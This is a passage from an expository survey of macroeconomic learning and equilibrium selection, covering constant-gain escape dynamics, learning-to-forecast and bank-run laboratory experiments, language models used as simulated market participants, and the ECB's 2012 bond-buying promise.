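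E-stability gives the same result. With the parameters Ashwin and colleagues use, a permanent one-point rise in expected inflation raises actual inflation in the long run by about 1.07 points near the middle steady state, but by only 0.89 near the outer ones. This feedback is positive, whereas Woodford's learnable sunspots need strong negative feedback, so the finding is compatible with them. The networks' only inputs were past inflation, past output and the current shocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned to follow an irrelevant signal. When the region of weak policy was wide enough, the networks settled on a path to only one of the outer steady states.

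Ashwin and colleagues then applied Lubik and Schorfheide's test for indeterminacy to 10,000 periods of the simulated data. The test overwhelmingly favoured a model with sunspots, though the simulation had none. It compares two linear models, neither of which allows for an economy that is pushed away from one steady state towards others. This is another reason to be cautious about the evidence that American policy in the 1970s was indeterminate.

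Some economists have started to estimate models with several "behavioural equilibria", in which people use simple forecasting rules and the resulting outcomes seem to confirm those rules. In *Multiple Equilibria and the Phillips Curve*, Casarin, Peruzzi and Raggi (2025) combine data on American inflation and output with the average forecasts of professional forecasters, and find support for more than one equilibrium. Forecasters reacted too little to news when inflation was high and persistent. After the mid-1990s, when inflation was low and stable, they forecast almost as if fully informed.

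Mayer and Raggi (2025), in *Estimation and inference in models with multiple behavioural equilibria*, show how to put confidence bands around the equilibria, and find that estimates behave unusually when two equilibria coincide. Estimating the equilibria from data could show which one people have been near, which learnability alone can't do when several are learnable.

### Two rival rules

McCallum has also long favoured a simpler selection rule. The minimal-state-variable solution is the one that uses no more variables than the model itself requires. In the inflation example, it makes inflation depend only on x. The exploding solution is

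π(t) = 1.5π(t−1) + 1.25x(t),

which adds last period's inflation even though neither the lenders' condition nor the bank's rule contains it. The minimal-state-variable rule also excludes every sunspot, since a sunspot is by definition a variable the model doesn't need.

The minimal-state-variable rule is easy to apply and needs no theory of learning, but it doesn't include an account of how people would reach the solution it selects. If a central bank holds its interest rate fixed in the New Keynesian model, people can't learn the minimal-state-variable solution. Evans and McGough point out that this is also the solution Cochrane prefers in that case, the one that stays bounded both going forward and when traced back into the past. The rule also doesn't always select a single solution, since models with a floor on interest rates can have several minimal-state-variable solutions.

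Farmer takes the opposite approach and treats beliefs as a fundamental, like tastes and technology. His belief function is an equation for how people form expectations from what they observe. Economists add it to an indeterminate model and estimate it from data. Farmer and colleagues published a related method in 2015, which Ashwin and colleagues use in their test. It treats people's surprise about inflation as a separate shock, and economists can estimate its size and its correlation with other shocks. With either method, people's forecasts can still be rational, because the model has many rational equilibria and the added equation only has to pick out one.

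The approaches disagree even in the simplest model, x(t) = βE[x(t+1)].

| β | Minimal-state-variable rule | Least-squares learning | Belief function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | x = 0 | x = 0 | x = 0, the only bounded solution |
| 1.25 | x = 0 | no bounded solution | a sunspot solution estimated from data |
| −2 | x = 0 | x = 0 or a sunspot solution, depending on the signals people watch | a sunspot solution estimated from data |

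With β = 1.25, which corresponds to a central bank that responds weakly to inflation (φ = 0.8), Farmer's method can select an equilibrium that least-squares learners would abandon. He could reply that the beliefs in his model come from evidence, while the learners are hypothetical. This is a reasonable defence when explaining the past, but policy advice requires the belief function to stay the same when policy changes. If people formed their beliefs by watching inflation under the old policy, a new policy would eventually change those beliefs, as the Lucas critique implies.

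## Escapes and repeated regime switches under constant-gain learning

Least-squares learners give each new observation less weight than the one before, which makes sense only if the economy stays the same. People who suspect that a policy or a technology has changed do better to discount old data, and the simplest way to do so is to keep the gain constant:

new belief = old belief + gain × (latest outcome − old belief).

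With a constant gain of 0.02, an observation loses half its weight after about 34 periods. Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, notes that constant-gain rules track a changing environment well and forecast well even when the learner's model is wrong. Learning also changes the environment, because people's revised forecasts alter the outcomes they are forecasting. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, simulated a population of constant-gain and least-squares learners. The constant-gain learners made much smaller errors, whatever the mix.

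The disadvantage is that beliefs never settle. In the linear model with feedback coefficient b, if random shocks to the outcome have a standard deviation of 1 and the gain is small, beliefs scatter around the equilibrium with a standard deviation of about √(gain/(2(1 − b))). With a gain of 0.02, that standard deviation is 0.08 in the farm market, where b = −0.5, and 0.46 in Hommes's positive-feedback market, where b = 20/21. A smaller gain narrows the scatter but makes people slower to notice a real change.

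### Mean dynamics and escapes

On average, constant-gain beliefs follow the same differential equation as least-squares beliefs. This average movement, called the mean dynamics, pulls beliefs back towards an E-stable equilibrium. Occasionally, a run of shocks pushes in one direction for long enough to carry beliefs far from the equilibrium, which is called an escape. Escapes can always recur under a constant gain because the effect of such runs does not fade over time, as it does under a decreasing gain.

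The theory of large deviations, a branch of probability about rare events, describes when and how escapes occur. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, apply it to learning. Their theorem assigns each equilibrium a barrier, which measures how unlikely the shocks must be to push beliefs out of a chosen region around it. As the gain shrinks, the expected time to escape grows like

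exp(barrier ÷ gain).

Halving the gain therefore squares this factor. The theorem also describes the route. There are countless ways for beliefs to leave, but when the gain is small nearly all escapes follow the one that requires the least unlikely shocks. Escapes thus happen at unpredictable times but along a predictable path. (The sharpest version of the result assumes that shocks are bounded.)

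To find the barrier, suppose first that there is one belief and that the noise is roughly normal. Pushing the belief off its average course has a cost per unit of time equal to the square of the push divided by twice the noise variance. The cheapest escape turns out to move outwards exactly as fast as the mean dynamics would bring the belief back. Adding up the cost along the way gives

barrier = the integral of 2 × (strength of the pull back) ÷ (noise variance).

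### Escape times in the startup example

Suppose Heitzig's oracle again advises a long series of startups, but now discounts old results. If it announces p, the next startup succeeds with probability g(p), and its next announcement is p + gain × (outcome − p), where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are E-stable, and 0.8 is the boundary between their basins of attraction.

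The strength of the pull is the difference between g(p) and p. Its integral is about 0.0003 from 0.9 down to 0.8 and about 0.039 from 0.1 up to 0.8. The equilibrium at 0.9 is therefore easier to leave than the one at 0.1, but these integrals can't give escape times because they leave out the noise. The variance of a single outcome is g(p)(1 − g(p)), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the pull by this variance before integrating, then doubling the result, gives barriers of 0.005 and 0.40. Using the exact distribution of a yes-or-no outcome instead of a normal approximation leaves the first barrier almost unchanged and lowers the second to 0.37.

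| Escape | Unweighted barrier | Weighted barrier | Average wait, gain 0.01 | Average wait, gain 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.9 down to 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | just under 3,000 startups | about 4 million startups |
| from 0.1 up to 0.8 | 0.039 | 0.37 | roughly 10¹⁹ startups | more than 10¹⁶⁰ startups |

The waits include the time beliefs take to move around, which the exponential factor leaves out. For the escape from 0.9 with a gain of 0.01, that factor is exp(0.5), or about 1.6, so the barrier hardly delays escape. With a gain of 0.001, the factor is about 150.

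The two rows differ because the escapes require different kinds of luck. When the oracle announces 0.85, startups succeed 85.5% of the time, and a typical escape requires that rate to fall to 84.5% for a while. When it announces 0.4, they succeed 31% of the time, and an escape upwards requires a rate of about 50%.

E-stability gives no reason to favor 0.1 or 0.9, but under constant-gain learning the oracle will, over a long enough period, announce something near 0.1 almost all the time. Cho and colleagues point out that game theorists had already used this kind of reasoning to select one of several equilibria. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob did so in 1993, as did Peyton Young. But this ranking may have little practical value. If the gain is 0.001 and the series starts near 0.9, several million startups will probably receive an optimistic forecast before the forecasts turn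 pessimistic.

### A government that repeatedly escapes high inflation

Beliefs can also escape when there is only one equilibrium. Thomas Sargent found this in simulations published in 1999 with a gain of 0.025, and Cho and colleagues worked out why it happens.

In the model, unemployment averages 5%, and inflation lowers it only when inflation is higher than the public expected. The government chooses a target for inflation, the public knows the target, and actual inflation differs from it by a random error. Average unemployment is therefore the same whether inflation is held steady at 5% or at zero. The government doesn't know this. It regresses unemployment on inflation, treats the estimated relationship as a fixed trade-off, and picks the target that minimizes the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. The random shocks to inflation and unemployment each have a standard deviation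 of 0.3.

There is a single self-confirming equilibrium, in which the government's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about policies it never tries. The government believes that

unemployment = 10 − inflation,

and sets a target of 5%. Random errors in inflation surprise the public, so each extra point really does lower unemployment by a point. The government never learns that a lower target would leave unemployment unchanged, because it never tries one. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap.

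An escape begins when unemployment happens to be high in periods of high inflation, which makes the trade-off between them look weaker. Suppose the estimated slope changes from −1 to −0.9 and the line still passes through the average point, where both rates are 5%. The government's best inflation target is now about 4.7%, at which it expects unemployment of about 5.25%. But the public also expects the lower inflation, so unemployment stays at 5% on average. The trade-off then looks weaker still, the government cuts its target again, and inflation soon approaches zero.

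Random shocks are needed only to start the escape. The mean dynamics oppose it near the equilibrium but reinforce it a little further out. QuantEcon's lecture *Escaping Nash Inflation*, which simulates the model again, starts the government with a slope of −0.6 and an intercept of 7 and then removes all shocks. The inflation target falls from 3.1% to 1.7% before climbing slowly back to 5%. At low inflation the target hardly changes, so most movements in inflation are again surprises, which do affect unemployment. As the government forgets the period when it was cutting inflation, it rediscovers the trade-off and starts to exploit it.

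Cho and colleagues plot simulated paths with gains such as 0.01 and 0.015. Inflation stays near 5% for a while, drops abruptly to about zero, drifts back up and later drops again. They compute a barrier of about 0.0005, so with a gain of 0.02 the exponential factor is only 1.025. QuantEcon confirms that escapes are frequent at that gain. The first comes after 77 periods on average, and the target is above 4% only a tenth of the time. The average wait rises to about 400 periods with a gain of 0.005 and 4,600 with a gain of 0.001. Escapes are therefore normal in this model at the gains economists usually assume, and the self-confirming equilibrium is a poor guide to average inflation.

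A government with a richer model escapes sooner. If its regression also includes the last two values of inflation and unemployment, it can come to believe that a trade-off exists only in the short run, which is enough to make it cut inflation. Cho and colleagues computed a barrier about fifty times smaller for this version. Williams later found a mistake in the method they used for that number, but not in the method for the simpler model. QuantEcon's simulations still support the comparison. With a gain of 0.02, the median first escape comes after 32 periods in the richer model and 62 in the simpler one.

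Other models with a single equilibrium can behave similarly. *Escapist Policy Rules* (Bullard and Cho, 2005) studies an economy whose central bank follows a Taylor-type rule and whose only equilibrium is learnable. The economy sometimes leaves that equilibrium for a long spell of low inflation and low interest rates, although the bank never abandons its rule. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024), two firms set prices with algorithms that keep re-estimating several models of the market. The setup rules out explicit and implicit collusion, yet both prices repeatedly rise to the level that colluding firms would choose.

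### Currency crises and hyperinflations

*Learning, Large Deviations, and Recurrent Currency Crises* (Kasa, 2000) applies the theory to a version of Obstfeld's currency model with three equilibria, two of them E-stable. People learn with a small gain how the government decides whether to devalue. The exchange rate then behaves almost as if it switched at random between two regimes, one for each E-stable equilibrium. During an escape, expectations of a devaluation rise suddenly without any large shock at the time. This may explain the timing of currency attacks, which the three-zone theory leaves unexplained.

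Kasa compared the model with the exchange-rate histories of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. The crises look much like the model's escape paths. Two-state switching models describe the histories well but had little power to predict crises, as one would expect if escapes start with a run of small shocks that each look ordinary when they happen.

Albert Marcet and Juan Pablo Nicolini studied South America's recurring hyperinflations in a 2003 paper. According to Evans and McGough, they found that the standard hyperinflation model fits these episodes well when people learn adaptively, but conflicts with the main facts when people have rational expectations. Sargent, Williams and Tao Zha later estimated learning models on South American hyperinflations.

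### Beliefs that take a lifetime to average out

Bouchaud and Farmer study an extreme case in which the feedback map is the 45-degree line. Each week a public signal is either optimistic or pessimistic, and the probability of an optimistic signal equals the average probability that people assign to it. Every probability from 0 to 1 is therefore self-fulfilling.

If people live for ever and learn by least squares, they soon agree on a probability, but it differs from one simulation run to the next. Bouchaud and Farmer instead give people a constant gain and an average life of about 50 years, and replace those who die with newcomers who hold random beliefs. Average opinion then wanders for ever. In their main calibration, it spends equal time at every probability between 0 and 1 in the very long run. But its starting point matters for a time comparable to a human life, while people's memory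 in the model is about 50 weeks. Bouchaud and Farmer call such a process quasi-non-ergodic, meaning that its long-run averages exist but nobody lives long enough to learn them from experience.

They also consider an S-shaped feedback map with two stable beliefs. Opinion then stays near one belief for a long time before switching quickly to the other, and the expected wait is again exponential in a barrier divided by the gain. They conclude that no one could know the probability of such a switch in practice, because it is too sensitive to the model's details. The startup example supports this conclusion, since lowering the gain from 0.001 to 0.0009 would nearly double the average wait near 0.9 and make the wait near 0.1 about 10¹⁸ times as long.

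### Gains, noise and assumed mistakes

Escape times are hard to predict because they are sensitive to the gain, which economists can't observe directly. Escapes depend just as much on the noise. Williams studies a monopolist that estimates the demand for its product, in a model with one self-confirming equilibrium. The firm repeatedly escapes to much higher prices when shocks to cost and demand are correlated, but not when they are independent. In Williams's model of share prices, escapes are only occasional large swings, which become rarer as the gain falls.

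The direction of an escape can depend on a detail of the learning rule. Recursive least squares uses a running estimate to scale its corrections, and this estimate lags behind when policy changes quickly. The lag drives the government's escape to low inflation. QuantEcon shows that if the estimate adjusted at once, the most likely escape in a version of the model with two-valued shocks would lead to higher inflation. According to *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, learners' assumptions about how the coefficients drift also affect the speed and direction of escapes, and some produce regular cycles around an E-stable equilibrium. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, where the government used a different updating rule, it escaped once and then apparently stayed at low inflation.

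The escapes to low inflation also require the government to believe a particular wrong model, one that leaves out the public's expectations. A different mistake would produce different escapes, or none. This makes the historical evidence hard to judge, because nearly all of it consists of models that economists have fitted to past inflation or exchange rates. A good fit shows that learning could have produced an episode, but it is weaker evidence that learning did, because the modeller chose the mistake and the gain knowing what had happened. The American disinflation after 1979 might have been such an escape, but a new Federal Reserve chairman who already doubted the trade-off between inflation and unemployment could have produced the same fall in inflation.

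## Laboratory experiments on coordinated expectations

An economist who fits a learning model to past inflation has to guess both how the economy works and how people forecast. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rules of the economy and can record every forecast.

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, each subject forecasts a price, a computer calculates the actual price from the group's average forecast, and the experimenter pays subjects for accuracy. The computer also makes all the other decisions, such as how much to plant or buy. Hommes (2017), in *From self-fulfilling mistakes to behavioral learning equilibria*, points out that the experiment therefore tests how people form expectations, since nothing else in the model is left to chance or to the subjects. He credits the design to two 1993 papers, one by Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder and the other by both of them with Stephen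 Spear.

### Six forecasters and one price

The best-known experiment uses the two markets introduced earlier, which share a self-confirming price of 60 and have feedback coefficients of −20/21 and +20/21. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports the experiment, in which 78 people, mostly students, forecast prices at the University of Amsterdam in February 2003. They worked in groups of six for 50 periods, with six groups in the negative feedback market and seven in the positive one. Subjects read a short description of their market without its equation. They could see past prices and their own forecasts, but not other people's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro.

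With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first but were close to 60 in most groups before the tenth period. With positive feedback, subjects agreed almost at once, but usually on the wrong price. In most of these groups the price moved slowly above and below 60, and in two it hovered above 60. Most forecasters were within 5% of the actual price by period 4 under positive feedback, but only by period 8 under negative feedback.

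Subjects with positive feedback had little reason to correct a shared mistake. If all six forecast 80, each still earned about 98% of the maximum payment, whereas the same forecast earned them nothing with negative feedback.

Many of the forecasts fit a trend-following rule:

forecast = last price + β × (last price − the price before it).

Subjects forecast by adding β times the last price change to the last price, though some started from a mixture of the last price and their own last forecast. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports an average β of 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. Suppose the last two prices in the positive market were 50 and 55. If everyone uses β = 1, they forecast 60, and the price is 60. After this second rise of 5 they forecast 65, and the price climbs to about 79 before it turns.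 With β = 0.67 it turns near 63, so the groups with large swings probably extrapolated more strongly than average. In the negative market, using β = 1 would soon make each forecast error more than twice the size of the last, so it makes sense that people there ignored trends.

Both equilibria are E-stable because both coefficients are below 1, so people who average past prices should reach 60 in either market, though extremely slowly with positive feedback. This prediction fits the negative-feedback market well. In the positive-feedback market, however, averaging would bring the price towards 60 from one side, without overshooting, so trend-following better explains the price over 50 periods.

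Trend-following can produce much larger errors when people forecast two periods ahead. In an experiment by Hommes and others (2008), subjects forecast the price of the share discussed earlier. They could have calculated its fundamental value of 60 from the dividend and interest rate, which they knew. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Machine Spirits*. In five of the six markets the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods, and the average peak across all six was about 790. The computer accepted no forecast above 1,000, but subjects learned this only if they tried to exceed it.

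In four of these five bubbles, the gap between the price and 60 grew significantly faster than 5% a period, so those four were not the explosive paths on which everyone forecasts correctly.

*Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, presents a theory in which prices are more volatile when people forecast over short horizons, because their expectations then feed back more strongly into prices. The paper's experiment supports this prediction.

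### Getting people to follow a sunspot

Marimon, Spear and Sunder tried to get subjects to follow a sunspot in an overlapping-generations economy. The economy had a steady state and an equilibrium in which the price alternated between two values. A cube on each screen alternated between red and yellow, one colour per period, so subjects could have used it to keep track of the cycle. They ignored it and settled on a steady state. The experimenters then made the size of the younger generation alternate between three and four, in step with the cube, which gave prices a real reason to cycle. *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility* (1992) reports that cycles driven by expectations appeared only after subjects had experienced a real one. This is weak evidence that the cube mattered, since people who remember a cycle can continue it without a signal.

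Later groups reached such a cycle without training. Hommes describes an experiment he ran with Jasmina Arifovic and Isabelle Salle, in which today's price was a sharply curved function of forecasts of tomorrow's price. In one version, one group settled on the steady state and another on a two-period cycle. In a second version, the economy had infinitely many cyclical and chaotic equilibria, yet both groups he shows reached a two-period cycle. A learner who estimates only the average price and the correlation between successive prices reaches the same outcomes. Both outcomes are compatible with E-stability, because people who average past prices can learn the steady state even when negative feedback is steep.

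*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of people following a random signal. Five buyers and five sellers traded a good that was worth more to buyers and cost sellers more if the median price in that period was at least 150. Expectations of either a high or a low price could therefore be self-fulfilling. Before each period, the experimenters publicly tossed a coin and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low".

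When traders submitted sealed bids and a single price cleared the market, the price followed the coin every time. In a double auction, where traders could watch bids and offers arrive, it followed the coin only sometimes. They could see where the price was heading, and those who preferred the other equilibrium could try to push it there. When the announcement was worded as "sunshine" or "rain", traders ignored it even in the sealed-bid market. This partly answers Woodford's question about which signal people would watch, since people in this market followed a signal only if it was obvious how to act on it.

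Dietmar Fehr, Frank Heinemann and Aniol Llorente-Saguer used an even simpler game. Two players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and both earned more the closer their numbers were. Any number is an equilibrium if both choose it, so theories of learning do little to predict which number a pair will settle on. Without a signal, pairs quickly settled on 50, the risk-dominant choice, which is roughly the best choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

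When both players saw the same random signal, 0 or 100, they chose that number. With two public signals they chose the average, which was 50 when the signals disagreed. Coordination broke down when players saw a private signal as well as a public one, because they couldn't ignore their private information, and their choices moved back to 50.

The strangest result was that players who had only private signals followed them if they were accurate enough, although this isn't an equilibrium. Suppose each player's signal matches the other's 90% of the time. If my signal is 100 and my partner follows hers, my best choice is 90. If she has worked this out too, my best choice is 82. Repeating this reasoning lowers it to 75.6 and eventually to 50. Subjects didn't go through these steps, which fits level-k reasoning better than any theory of equilibrium.

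*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) studies an economy where firms are more productive when other firms employ more people. It has three steady states, with higher profits in the higher ones, and a sunspot equilibrium that switches between the highest and the lowest. Some groups followed the random announcements, while others seemed to converge to the high or the low state. This agrees with E-stability, which normally favours the outer two of three equilibria. But some groups stayed at the low state, so higher profits weren't enough to make every group coordinate on the high one.

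In Duffy and Fisher's market, as in the economy with three steady states, the signal determined which outcome occurred, but each outcome could also have occurred without it. These experiments therefore support the idea that a random signal can select among equilibria. They are much weaker evidence for sunspots that fluctuate around a single steady state and must switch at a particular rate.

### Bank runs

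The Diamond–Dybvig model allows bank runs that experimental depositors tend to avoid. Rod Garratt and Todd Keister put subjects in groups of five, each with a bank that would pay them most if nobody withdrew early. No group reached the equilibrium in which all five withdraw, and most reached the one in which nobody does. They then had the computer occasionally force a randomly chosen subject to withdraw, without telling the others whether a withdrawal was forced. Voluntary withdrawals became much more common, especially when subjects had several chances to withdraw and could react to earlier withdrawals.

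With groups of ten, Philippe Madiès also found that complete runs were rare. Partial runs were much more common, even though they are not equilibria of the model. Threatening to suspend withdrawals worked well, but insurance covering 25% or 75% of deposits did almost nothing. (Andrew Schotter and Tanju Yorulmazer, whose subjects could withdraw in any of four periods, found that partial insurance did make runs less severe.)

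In bank-run experiments by Jasmina Arifovic, Janet Hua Jiang and Yiping Xu, ten depositors earned at least as much by waiting as by withdrawing only if a minimum share of them waited. The researchers varied that share across experimental economies. Runs were usual when it was about 70% or more and unusual when it was low. Near the boundary, a group's behavior was hard to predict. Arifovic and Jiang later showed that a sunspot can also start a run in the laboratory.

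Risk dominance correctly predicts the direction of this result. A depositor who thinks each of the others is equally likely to wait or withdraw expects about half of them to wait, so she should withdraw once the required share is much above 50%. The subjects kept waiting at somewhat higher shares than this predicts. E-stability helps less, since both the run and the quiet outcome are locally stable and it doesn't determine where the boundary between them lies.

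In Diamond's example, about 44 of the 75 depositors who have a choice (58%) must wait to prevent a run. The experiments with groups of ten suggest that such a bank would often be safe. But the bank also has 25 depositors who need their money early, and forced withdrawals in Garratt and Keister's experiment made the other participants much more likely to withdraw.

### Central banks that respond more or less than one for one

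Economists have also used the learning-to-forecast design to test the Taylor principle. Subjects forecast inflation and output, and a computer uses their forecasts to calculate what happens in a New Keynesian economy. In experiments by Tiziana Assenza, Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and Domenico Massaro, inflation was more stable when the central bank raised its interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation. Some groups converged and others kept oscillating.

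This is good evidence for the policy advice, but it does little to show whether determinacy or learnability is responsible, because in the basic model both change at a response of exactly one when the central bank responds only to inflation. At that point any constant rate of inflation can sustain itself, so forecasts far from the target can still be almost right. The oscillations again suggest that people were following trends.

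In *Learning Integrated Inflation Forecasts in a Simple Multi-agent Macroeconomic Model*, LeBaron and Smith (2024) replaced the subjects with simulated forecasters who copied whichever simple rules had been most accurate. When these forecasters expected changes in inflation to be nearly permanent, inflation became persistent enough to confirm that expectation. In some cases, a different interest-rate rule led them to abandon such forecasts and made inflation much more stable. This shows how the process could work, but the simulated forecasters disagreed less than professional ones do, and their errors had a different pattern.

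### Bigger groups and other kinds of people

A subject in a group of six controls a sixth of the average forecast, so one typing error can move the market. In Amsterdam, for example, a few wild forecasts made the swings under positive feedback larger. Te Bao, Myrna Hennequin, Cars Hommes and Domenico Massaro tested whether individual errors cancel out in bigger groups by putting 21 to 32 people in each market. Large bubbles still appeared in six of seven markets. People were following the same trend, so their errors did not cancel. Hommes raised this possibility against Muth's assumption that individual errors cancel out.

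Students may also forecast differently from professionals. In Amsterdam, the few older students and non-students seemed to be less accurate than the rest, and gender and field of study made no significant difference to earnings. These comparisons provide little evidence about people who forecast for a living. Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber found that bubbles still form when participants have experience of the same kind of market, so inexperience alone probably isn't the cause.

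Using larger groups doesn't resolve the objection that experimenters plant the beliefs they later find. Duffy and Fisher chose the signal, announced it to everyone and gave it a name that implied how traders should respond. Their experiment shows that people can coordinate on a sunspot once somebody has supplied one, but it can't show how often this happens in an economy where people could follow any of thousands of signals. Fifty periods is also far too short to test what people would learn in the long run, particularly when the feedback coefficient is close to 1.

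### Language models as subjects

Since 2024, researchers have repeated several of these experiments with language models in place of people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 into the two Amsterdam markets. With negative feedback, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods to reach 60 and GPT-3.5 about 25, compared with about 10 for people. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. Both models followed trends only in the positive-feedback market, as people do, and GPT-4's average β was close to the human value.

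The copies were more alike than human subjects, and the results depended on the set-up. GPT-4 failed to converge in either market when it could see only its most recent answer, but converged when it could see its last three. Random variation in the output also affected the results. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.50, although the agent still predicted a rise in its written explanation.

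Newer models differ much more from each other. Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 share experiment with 15 of them, using six copies of the same model in each market. Five models formed bubbles, and three forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. A selection shows the range:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
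|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 66 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

Qwen3-14B comes closest to human behaviour on most measures, but its bubbles grow faster and last longer. It formed no bubbles when the experimenters switched off its reasoning. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need forecasters capable enough to extrapolate a trend but who don't work out the fundamental value. This also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. On their account, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people are, and another 2025 study found that more recent reasoning models stay near the fundamental value.

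A model that forecasts 60 in a market with copies of itself may forecast differently alongside other models. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, 26 of 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. They also placed one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. The Gemini agent started by forecasting 60 but earned less than it could have, so it began forecasting what the others would forecast. It then earned more than they did on average, and the bubbles became sharper. For this agent, as for the lone farmer in Muth's market, the equilibrium forecast was a mistake.

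Some of the models, including Gemini-3-Flash and o3, could identify the original experiment or describe its main result, so they may have drawn on accounts of it in their training data. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing the experiment, which makes its resemblance to people more interesting.

The bank-run results look less human. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave 15 copies of a model deposits in a bank that would survive if they left their money in. They tested seven models with five banks each, and 27 of the 35 banks failed within the 12 rounds. All five banks failed with four of the models, while none failed with DeepSeek. Human subjects in the simplest experiments rarely panicked like this, but the comparison isn't fair because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was likely and had no human subjects.

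Their method may also have caused some of the runs. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer used that probability to draw its action at random. An agent that reports 5% every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in 12 rounds. These accidental withdrawals resemble the forced ones that unsettled Garratt and Keister's subjects, because the other agents see the bank weaken without knowing why.

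*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the run on Silicon Valley Bank with language-model depositors connected by a social network. About 81% of the uninsured depositors and 35% of the insured ones withdrew. Theory predicts more withdrawals among the uninsured, but fully insured depositors should have had no reason to run. Like Madiès's subjects, the agents produced partial runs that no equilibrium of the model explains.

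Fu and colleagues then let depositors promise to stay, with the computer enforcing the promise. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors organised this themselves, and to 29% when the bank asked for promises without paying for them. It fell only to 46% when the bank paid, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Episodes in which more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Some of that difference may reflect which models were inclined to stay anyway. But depositors who had made no promise also withdrew less when others had, and one of them cited the certified total of commitments as its reason for staying.

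## Central bank announcements as a way to select an equilibrium

A central bank's announcement can lead people to all expect the same equilibrium if they believe it, because everyone hears it and knows that others have heard it too. Nobody enforces the announcement, though, whereas the simulated depositors who promised to stay could rely on one another because a computer enforced their promises.

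A central bank may publish a forecast, for example that interest rates will stay low because the economy is weak. It may also commit to something it will later be tempted not to do, such as keeping rates low after the economy recovers. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues at the Chicago Fed called the first kind of guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. A bank can also threaten to act only if people start moving towards an outcome it wants to prevent, and if the threat works, the bank never has to carry it out. Diamond's bank made this kind of threat when it announced that it would pay only the first 25 depositors.

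A central bank's forecast leaves the feedback map unchanged and at most moves people from one fixed point to another. A commitment changes the outcome even at the equilibrium people reach. A threat changes the map only away from the desired equilibrium, to remove the other fixed points.

### The bond-buying promise of 2012

In late July 2012, investors demanded yields of about 7.5% on Spain's ten-year bonds and about 6.5% on Italy's. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. He announced on 2 August that it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank published the terms of the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB set no limit in advance on how much it would buy. It would concentrate on bonds maturing within three years, rank equally with other creditors, and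 buy the bonds only of countries that accepted conditions.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how yields changed on the three announcement dates and the day after each, controlling for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. Two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points in Italy and Spain, and ten-year yields by about 1 point, while German and French yields hardly changed. The falls showed no sign of reversing within five days. By the end of 2012, Spain's ten-year yield was near 5.3% and Italy's near 4.5%. No country has applied for the programme, and the ECB has never bought a bond under it.

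A small example shows how a promise could do this without any purchases. Suppose a government must borrow 100 for a year. There is a 10% chance of a recession, in which it could repay at most 105. Otherwise it could repay up to 120. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults and lenders recover 50. Lenders require an average repayment of 102.

If lenders expect the government to repay in all circumstances, they ask for 102, and it can always pay. If they expect a default in a recession, they ask for about 107.8, because 0.9 × 107.8 + 0.1 × 50 is about 102. The government can't pay 107.8 in a recession, so this expectation is also correct. Interest rates of 2% and 7.8% are therefore both self-fulfilling. (Guillermo Calvo published a model of this kind in 1988.)

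If the central bank promises to lend any amount at 4%, the government will never owe more than 104, which it can repay even in a recession. Private investors are then willing to lend at 2%, and the central bank lends nothing.

To rule out the bad equilibrium, the central bank must be ready to lend almost three quarters of the 100 at 4%. If it would lend only 20, and investors charged 7.8% on the rest, the government would owe about 107 and still default in a recession.

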